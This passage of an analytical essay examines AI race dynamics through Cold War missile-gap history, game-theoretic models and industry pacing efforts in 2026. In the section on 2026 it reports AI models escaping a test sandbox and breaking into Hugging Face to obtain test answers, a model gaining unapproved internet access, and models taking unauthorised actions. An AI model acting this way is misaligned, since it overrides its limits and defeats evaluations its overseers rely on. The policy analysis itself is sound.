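But the disagreement between the services suggests that interests also mattered. The Air Force had ICBMs to build and bombers to protect, and a high estimate of Soviet forces helped justify its budget. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so a low estimate suited them. Their estimates were much closer to the truth, but this does not prove that they were more honest. The CIA fits this explanation less well, because it had no missiles to buy and still gave high figures. Ellsberg's account also needs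 some caution, since he wrote it decades later as a critic of nuclear weapons.

At least some of the people who believed in the gap were sincere. Belfield quotes Ellsberg's recollection that he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, turned down RAND's generous retirement plan because they did not expect to live long enough to benefit. As with the bankers who bought houses at the top of the market, this is good evidence that they weren't lying, but it doesn't show whether they made an honest mistake or deceived themselves. Ellsberg recalled that they believed they understood the danger better than generals or the president, and he described this belief as "an enlivening burden". That sounds like Niebuhr's intellectual pride, though people who were right about such a danger might feel the same. Politicians may not even have been sincere. Belfield notes that it is still unclear whether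 John F. Kennedy believed in the gap or just found it useful against the Republicans.

The government classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, which helped keep the myth alive. In October, a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech that told the Soviets that the Americans had seen through their bluff. The United States did not slow its missile programme, which could still have been a hedge against the Soviets building hundreds of missiles later, as they did. But Ellsberg thought the low count should have led to a more basic change of mind, because the Soviets had passed up their only chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States, which was strong evidence that they were not planning to conquer the world.

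These were not the only American misjudgements of the period:

| Subject | What US officials expected | What they later found |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | A German lead | No large bomb project |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Probably not before 1953 | A test in 1949 |
| Soviet long-range bombers | Hundreds in the mid-1950s | About 30 of the feared type in 1956 |
| Soviet ICBMs | Several hundred by 1960–61 | Four in 1961 |

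Three of the four are overestimates, but this is weak evidence of how common each kind of mistake is, because Belfield chose mistaken races as cautionary tales and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample. American officials also underestimated a threat, the Soviet atomic bomb. Houghton attributes this to the dismantling of the wartime intelligence organisation. Officials assumed they had years to rebuild it, so they had little information about the Soviet programme, and because of their poor estimates they saw no hurry. A follower of Niebuhr could explain the underestimate by national pride, which made it hard to imagine anyone catching up so quickly, and the missile gap by the Air Force's ambition, but Niebuhr's account gives no way to predict which motive will prevail.

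### How threats grow without bad motives

Governments can also exaggerate a threat when nobody gains from the exaggeration. The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis explained in 1978 what makes it better or worse. The dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. If defending is easier, and each side can see that the other is building only fortifications, both can be safe at once. AI seems to meet the second condition for danger, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running a shopping website, designing medicines or planning cyberattacks.

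In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis developed Butterfield's idea about frightened rivals into the spiral model, in which each side takes the other's frightened response as proof of hostility and arms further, which frightens the other more.

Suppose two countries each want only to match the other, but each overestimates the other's missile count by a fifth. If both start with 100, each thinks the other has 120 and builds up to that number. Each then thinks the other has 144. After four rounds, both have about 207 missiles, although neither wanted an advantage.

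Jervis thought ordinary habits of mind could keep such a spiral going. People interpret new information to fit what they already believe, and they see a rival's behaviour as more planned and unified than it is. A delay, an accident or a quarrel between two ministries can look like part of a strategy. He doubted that wishful thinking was as common in foreign policy as many people supposed.

The Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s shows how hard it can be to correct a suspicion. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet leaders then built what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because they assumed the Americans would cheat. The Americans had in fact stopped, but their announcement couldn't prove it, because a government that was cheating would have announced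 the same thing.

Jervis thought some conflicts fit the spiral model and others fit a deterrence model, in which one side wants to expand and takes restraint as weakness. Reassurance can end a spiral but may encourage an aggressor, while threats can stop an aggressor but make a spiral worse. A rival's build-up is consistent with both models, so each side can easily choose the wrong response.

The spiral model explains much of the missile gap without reference to greed or pride. It explains less well why the military services disagreed, because officers who feared the same enemy and shared the same habits of mind should have made similar mistakes.

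### Whether the United States and China are racing

Many American politicians and executives say that the United States is racing China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, he found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its investments showed that it was racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at every mental task. He concluded that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States.

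Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agreed in 2025 that no AGI race was under way. They pointed out that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that companies were giving away many of their best models. They count a country as racing only if its main aim in developing AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. By that standard, a government that wants a strong AI industry is not necessarily racing, even if its companies compete fiercely.

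In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found no clear sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It also questioned whether the American government was racing consistently, because Washington had let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek has also named AGI as its goal. These statements make it hard to argue that only Americans talk about such a race. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it would have reason to build data centres and make grand promises about them even if nobody was racing. Sceptics who discount what American executives say about AI should discount Wu's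 announcement as well.

China's official AI plans are ambitious, but they are mostly not about superintelligence. In 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI throughout the economy, with a target of more than 90 percent adoption for some kinds of AI product by 2030. A country could reach both goals without building superintelligence. However, published plans can't rule out a secret programme like the Manhattan Project.

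The evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports the view that the race is commercial and that some Chinese companies share the American companies' aims. It gives much less support to the claim that the Chinese state has started a crash programme to reach superintelligence first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the claim could become true because people believe it. In the trust game with a 20 percent chance of disaster, a government holds back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 44 percent. An American government that put China's chance of holding back at 60 percent would hold back too. If exaggerated reports lowered its estimate to 40 percent, it would race, and China would then have good reason to race too.

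Some people who warn of a Chinese lead have an interest in doing so. AI companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation, including rules about training AI on copyrighted material. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats, though it allows that some of the lobbyists probably believe what they say. The Air Force was in a similar position in the 1950s. But most of the writers who deny that there is a race want governments to show restraint, so their conclusion also serves their aims.

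### Telling interested error from plain error

Investigators would first have to establish whether the estimate was wrong. That was possible for missiles, which American satellites could photograph. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the AI expert Missy Cummings has warned that countries can easily fake progress in AI, which would make a bluff like Khrushchev's harder to expose. Belfield suggests watching how a rival uses its computing power, what its government spends, and whether its leading researchers suddenly stop publishing.

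It would be most useful to compare people with the same information but different interests. Researchers could give the same evidence about Chinese chips, spending and AI models to analysts at AI companies, at firms that only buy AI, and at agencies with no stake in the answer. If the analysts were simply mistaken, their errors should not depend on who employed them. If analysts at AI companies consistently judged China to be closer behind than the other analysts did, their employers' interests would be a likely cause, though those companies may also attract people who already worry about China.

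Following the same people over time would avoid that problem. A company might warn Congress that China is about to overtake it and, in the same month, assure investors that its lead is secure. New evidence could hardly explain the difference. The company's internal messages might show whether its leaders were lying or, as Niebuhr would expect, told their own staff the same convenient story.

How people respond to good news is also evidence of whether they honestly fear a rival. If they do, they should want to know if the fear is mistaken, and should act differently after finding out that it is. Groves's intelligence mission is consistent with wanting to know. The decision to silence Rotblat seems less consistent with honest fear, but secrecy alone proves little, because governments also have to protect their sources.

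If China began a crash programme in response to an American one, people who had warned that China was racing would appear to have been right all along. Only estimates and evidence from before the American programme could show whether they were right.

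## The attempt to slow AI development in 2026

Between July and early December 2026, the leaders of the main American AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, no company should pause alone, because racing leaves it better off whatever its rivals do. On the bleakest reading of Niebuhr, leaders would praise restraint and then find high-minded reasons to put it off, which fits the public statements but not the pauses.

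### From the employees' statement to the Washington summit

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards, on 28 July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its site listed 1,171 signers at one point, and the count had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

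The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause later. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

Common knowledge helps in a trust game, where two companies may race only because neither knows what the other wants. It would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but players in that game also gain from an agreement that someone else enforces, so the signers' request for government help would still make sense. The statement therefore fits either game. It fits Niebuhr's theory less well, since he expected groups to treat internal critics as disloyal, and here senior executives signed alongside their staff. But they risked little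 by signing, because the statement required nothing of their companies.

By 11 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had convinced him. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And the attack on Hugging Face had made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, in three steps:

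1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

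Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, but the other two depended on what others did. This is roughly how a company in a trust game should behave if it wants to hold back but doubts its rivals. Letting inspectors in slows it only a little and makes its later promises easier to believe, while slowing down alone could lose it the race.

Support came within hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly known as xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis also agreed. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but be worth it.

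These endorsements are weak evidence that the companies wanted to slow down. In both games, every company gains when its rivals hold back, so even a company that meant to keep racing had reason to endorse a slowdown. The companies also faced new political pressure. Midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

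David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they were only after favourable regulation or votes. But in either game, an honest company that doubted its rivals would also have refused, so a refusal would have proved little about the companies' motives.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists President Trump's pushback among the obstacles to the plan, along with competition, profit and the difficulty of getting China to cooperate. In September, Berkowitz saw no similar change of attitude in China. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, and he wanted to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips.

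An American may see this as prudence, but a Chinese official could reasonably see it as a plan in which both countries slow down and the United States stays ahead. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai had interpreted an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated pause as part of a safety narrative that strengthened the company's market position. Some Americans were just as suspicious of that proposal. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

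Both accounts predict this kind of suspicion. A clear-sighted rival discounts a promise that a cheat would also make, while Butterfield's frightened rival cannot believe that the other side is afraid. If the other side followed its promise with a sacrifice that outsiders could check, the clear-sighted rival should become less suspicious, while Butterfield's would look for the trick in that evidence too.

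Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month. Their governments agreed to hold regular talks on what Trump now preferred to call "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs. Even two governments determined to race could have accepted this agreement, since neither had to slow down. The channel could still help with the problem Butterfield described if one side used it to explain an accident that would otherwise look like an attack.

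### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

The two companies took these main steps:

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run on hold |
| By 1 September | Anthropic | Paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
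| 15 October | Anthropic | Announced employee-like access for six METR staff |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | Announced agreements with four outside assessors |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model |

OpenAI explained its August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Smaller training runs continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Anthropic's partial pause followed tests in which its models took unauthorised actions. Anthropic let each reassigned team return to its usual work only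 after meeting set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the July statement for OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's partial one. But a company whose AI has just broken into someone else's computers has reasons to stop that are unrelated to trust or conscience. It could face lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, and it may not know how to prevent a repeat. A commentator on X, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of anything.

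The government also forced some delays. Nolan reports that export controls had kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases fit Niebuhr's view that groups seldom restrain themselves without coercion. However, the restrictions applied to releasing models, not to developing them.

Meanwhile, both companies kept releasing products and raising money. In its August announcement, OpenAI mentioned early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability. Nolan describes this as the level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it could build better controls. Less than four weeks later, Astra was on sale, and Siddiqui reports that heavy use had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI may not have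 broken its pledge, which allowed work to resume once the controls were better. Niebuhr's prediction about unenforced pledges is hard to test because a company that decides for itself when its controls are good enough can keep its word and still go ahead whenever it wants.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such offering on record. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), a securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Some of that computing could go to safety research. But a company with commitments of that size needs its revenue to keep growing, so each one makes it more expensive to hold back later. Collective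 egoism and game-theoretic models both predict that companies will make such commitments when they doubt that a slowdown will last.

### Inspectors and the problem of measurement

The evaluator agreements were probably the year's most useful result for the trust problem. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, and said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI's four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, also publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). This independence may matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts more easily when a firm cannot hide a lead for long.

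The agreements also show one company's voluntary step influencing another. Altman had called the idea great within days of Amodei's essay and said OpenAI would follow. A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not follow a rival's step if doing so slowed it down. But evaluators slow a company very little, and OpenAI was already working with METR on a review of its incidents before Amodei wrote the essay.

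Inspectors also need something to measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than bigger training runs. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs could therefore leave much of the race unrestricted. China's progress would also be hard to monitor by counting its chips.

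Kaplan's findings partly support Anthropic's approach, because Amodei wants rules that block a model when its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities, and these rules require judging capability. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who studies ways of pacing AI, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) for capping the computing power that companies use for AI research instead. Kaplan's paper also gives this idea some support, since it calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

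### How much Anthropic gave up

Anthropic's November delay is the hardest fact to explain with a strict prisoner's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from its frontier teams to safety work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

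A LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model gives a median estimate of only two or three days for how long the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research, which is most of the work that leads to those capabilities, continues during the pause.

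Both could be right, because Amodei was estimating how far Anthropic might fall behind its rivals, and Lifland was estimating how much time the world gains. A company that slows down alone can lose ground without making anyone much safer. But Lifland favours a full pause, so a low estimate of the time gained supports his position, just as a high estimate of Anthropic's sacrifice supports Amodei's.

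Investors did not seem to expect much of a loss. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters. The rise may have had unrelated causes, and some investors may have thought better security made the company more valuable.

The 14-day wait is easier to interpret, because Amodei also said how long he would like the law to make everyone wait. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, so Anthropic would wait alone for between a sixth and a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

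The incentive models would predict a gap of this kind. In the precipice model, teams that care about the danger take some precautions even when their rivals are less careful, and they take more when everyone else does too. A company that is ahead can also be more cautious than the others. The delay therefore counts against a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can only race or hold back, but not against the incentive account as a whole.

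The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic who thinks the danger is extreme, had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls the 14-day wait inadequate and says it amounts to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off, with waits totalling 84 days. Niebuhr would have expected a group to make a small sacrifice and describe it as a large one, though in his bleakest passages he expects even less from a group that nobody is forcing.

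It is also possible that the delay did not set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of the work anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake delay. The METR staff may be able to settle this by checking when Anthropic had planned to start and what its computers did in the meantime. January should provide a better test. If a rival overtakes Anthropic while Anthropic's security is still below the new standard, the company would lose more ground by waiting longer and would have to explain itself if it started on schedule.

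### The argument for staying at the frontier

Amodei still called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits were great and that building AI safely was possible. He also restated Anthropic's reason for being in the race, a strategy he calls the Race to the Top, in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to copy them. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

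Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that it would be a bad bet for a careful company to stop by itself. He supposed that AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does.

Suppose also that the careful company has two rivals and that all three are equally likely to finish first. If it stays, the chance of a good outcome is the average of 80, 60 and 60 percent, or about 67 percent. If it leaves, the chance is 60 percent. Given these assumptions, the company should stay, even though it thinks there is a one-in-three chance of disaster. The models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues give the argument some support, because in both a player that holds back alone does little to reduce the danger from a determined rival.

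But this calculation treats the rivals' safety as fixed. If the careful company's presence made everyone hurry and lowered each company's chance of success by more than about 7 points, the careful company would do better to leave. Under the precipice model, the effect could be much larger. When teams have no information about capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ = 1, adding a third team to a two-team race raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 33 percent. However, leaving would achieve nothing if a new competitor took the departing company's place. And if the Race to the Top raised each rival's chance of success from 60 to 70 percent, staying would bring the overall chance of success to about 73 percent.

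The case also depends on how safe the company thinks its AI is. If its AI really had a 70 percent chance of turning out well instead of 80, the benefit of staying would fall from about 7 points to about 3. If it was no safer than its rivals, staying would bring no benefit apart from any influence on them. The inference is sound, but its most important premise is the company's view of its own safety, which is the belief it is least likely to judge impartially. Every developer has a motive to think itself unusually careful, and outsiders have little way to check.

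Several writers were suspicious for this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei "has to take this position", because only a belief that careful work can make AI safe enough would justify Anthropic's strategy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was already winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. This argument is reasonable, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, because it put the time to slow down after the company had taken the lead.

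A convenient belief can still be true, and Niebuhr's suspicion is fair only if a company's conduct could count against it. Mowshowitz points to one possible test. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. A company that mainly wanted to improve the industry should therefore be willing to fall to a close second when staying first would require it to cut safety, while one that had confused its mission with its own success would always find reasons to reject second place. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not.

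Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is more than most competitors in a race offer, but the promise depends on the company's beliefs, which self-deception would affect. The promise would be stronger if someone outside the company decided when the condition had been met. Amodei partly addresses this by proposing that the government be able to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

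### Whether careful employees should leave

Employees of AI companies face a smaller version of the same choice. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026).

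Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic, publicly agreed that the danger was serious, which doesn't fit Niebuhr's picture of a group that cannot tolerate criticism. The Manhattan Project's security officers, by contrast, had made Joseph Rotblat hide his reasons for leaving. But Hubinger did not reach Coxon's conclusion. A company that can openly discuss a 10 percent risk of extinction while continuing to build AI may have found a way to accommodate its critics without being much restrained by them.

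On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, appealed to employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Niebuhr's paradox of patriotism supports this advice, because conscientious people who work hard for a company make it stronger whatever it does. The counterargument is that a race already favours those who worry least, and the companies would become more reckless if everyone who worried about safety left.

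Whether cautious employees add more to a company's safety or to its speed probably depends on how many of them there are and whether they can change decisions. In the experiment with three-person groups, two members who wanted to cooperate got their way far more often than one did. A few cautious engineers in a company determined to win may add more to its speed than to its safety. If cautious employees are close to a majority, or control a decision such as whether a model is ready for release, their departure could remove one of the few checks the company has.

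## What each account recommends, and where the advice conflicts

Someone who blames a race on incentives will try to change the consequences of racing, while someone who blames it on pride will care more about stopping the racers from judging their own conduct. The same policy often serves both aims, but the two accounts lead to nearly opposite advice about whether competitors should merge.

### Merging the competitors

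In the precipice model, a team cuts safety only to beat its rivals. If all the teams merged, the resulting team would have no rivals and would take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge.

A partial merger can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on who merges. Suppose three teams have publicly known capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the two strongest teams merged and kept a capability of 0.9, their lead would be 0.5 and the risk would disappear. But if the two weaker teams merged and reached 0.9 by pooling their talent, the race would be a tie, and neither side would take any precautions.

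Niebuhr's distrust of unchecked power counts against having a single developer. He wrote that "man's inclination to injustice makes democracy necessary" (quoted in the EBSCO overview). A sole developer would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and employees who objected to its conduct could not take their skills to a competitor. The precipice model leaves out what the winner does with a working AI. It also gives a monopolist no reason to skimp on precautions, because their only drawback in the model is that they slow a team relative to its rivals. In reality, precautions would still require money and time from a monopolist, and leaders who had convinced themselves that their AI was safe might see no need for them.

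However, a race can also end with one unchecked developer if the first to build a powerful AI gains lasting dominance. Niebuhr's objection to a merger is strongest when the rivals would otherwise survive and keep one another in check.

Suppose that they would, that a race carries a 42 percent chance of disaster, and that a merger would cut this to 5 percent. Suppose also that the merged developer might abuse its power, and that this would be half as bad as a disaster. The merger is then safer as long as the chance of abuse is below about 78 percent. If the race carried only a 10 percent chance of disaster, oversight would have to keep the chance of abuse below about 11 percent. A merger therefore needs much better oversight when the race it replaces is fairly safe.

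The overseers would have to do what rivals used to do, including finding faults the developer would rather overlook. They would need access to unreleased systems, the power to stop work, and a budget that did not depend on the developer. They would also have to reassure other countries. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Humility of Restraint* (2021) explains that Niebuhr thought a state's concentrated power controls competing interests at home but frightens other nations. If the US government merged the American companies, it might end the race between them but also convince China that a new Manhattan Project had begun. Overseers who all answered to Washington would do little to change that impression.

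### What rivals should know about each other

The advice about secrecy drawn from the two models seems contradictory because it applies to different situations. In the precipice model, knowing a rival's strength can make teams reckless, a warning that applies when rivals have no agreement. Once rivals have an agreement, the concern is that hidden progress undermines pacing, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and reaching agreements.

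Inspectors could check compliance with an agreement without revealing much about each company's strength by reporting only whether a company is within the limit, not how close it is. This works less well if the limit is itself a level of capability, because reporting that a company has reached it reveals how strong that company is.

Another reason Niebuhr wanted outside judges was that he thought nations lacked the "rational capacity of self-transcendence" that self-criticism requires. An outsider can tell a group how dangerous its own work is, but the teams in the precipice model already know this and would not need to be told.

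An accurate judge can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on which mistakes the judge corrects. In the extended precipice model, accurate evidence lowers the risk if teams had underrated the danger, but raises the risk if they had overrated it. The safety case for outside judges therefore relies partly on Niebuhr's expectation that groups usually err in their own favour.

### When regulation is excessive

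The Anh Han, who helped run the experiment with the £2 prize, had earlier used a similar race to study regulation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers competing for a large prize. A careful developer moves at speed 1. One that cuts corners moves at a higher speed, s, but has probability p of losing everything. Developers that finish together share the prize. Over many races, developers copy those that earn more.

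If the race is short, the prize matters far more than any profits along the way. Two developers that both cut corners reach it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. They would do better if both were careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

What the players learn to do depends on how each strategy performs against both kinds of opponent. A careful player gets half the prize against another careful player and nothing against a corner-cutter, for a total of ½. A corner-cutter gets the whole prize against a careful player and half against another corner-cutter. That makes 1½, which has to be multiplied by s for speed and by 1 − p for risk. Caution spreads more easily than corner-cutting when

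p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

| Chance that a corner-cutter loses everything | Better for the developers together | What they learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners |
| 33–78% | Be careful | Cut corners |
| Above 78% | Be careful | Be careful |

With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because one reckless developer is enough to beat four careful ones. The lower threshold stays at 33 percent.

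Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only when the risk from cutting corners is in the middle range. When the risk is higher, developers are careful anyway, and when it is lower, a rule against cutting corners would stop them from taking risks worth taking.

In a long race, where the prize is distant and everyday profits matter more, they also find cases where risk should be encouraged. Suppose two developers share a market worth 4 per round and safety costs each of them 1. If both are careful, each earns 1. If both cut corners, each earns 2 but has a 40 percent chance of losing it, for an average of 1.2. Players still tend to settle on caution when some of them respond to corner-cutting by cutting corners too, because the first corner-cutter then loses its advantage but still bears the risk.

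These conclusions are based only on what the developers gain and lose. At a 30 percent risk in a short race, cutting corners raises their average earnings by just 5 percent. If each setback also did the public harm worth more than about a ninth of what the developer stood to win, society would be better off with careful developers. An AI disaster could do far more harm. Han and colleagues also considered setbacks that harm the other developer, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. But their model leaves out people outside the race, so their warning about excessive regulation applies best to technologies whose failures hurt mainly the companies that make them.

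### When pledges work

A regulator may also not know which range it is dealing with, since the danger of a new technology often becomes clear only after many people use it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, suggest pledges as a way around this problem. Before a race, two developers can pledge to be careful, and the pledge takes effect only if both sign. If one then cuts corners, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. Nobody punishes a developer that openly refuses to sign.

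The players who enforce these pledges are careful only with other signers. They cut corners too when they face a developer that will not sign, so refusing to sign does not bring an easy win. Open risk-takers prevail when the danger is low, but signers who punish cheats prevail in much of the middle range of danger.

The penalty has to slow the cheat much more than it slows the punisher. Suppose it lowers a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If imposing it lowers the punisher's speed from 1 to 0.7, the punisher is now faster than the cheat. If the punisher also loses a full point, it stops, and Han and colleagues find that some cheats can then survive. An outside institution avoids this problem because it is not in the race. But its penalty still has to be large enough, and halving it made the middle range less safe. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide how often to monitor an AI's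 output. In that model too, strong punishment makes safe development more attractive, and weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even take over.

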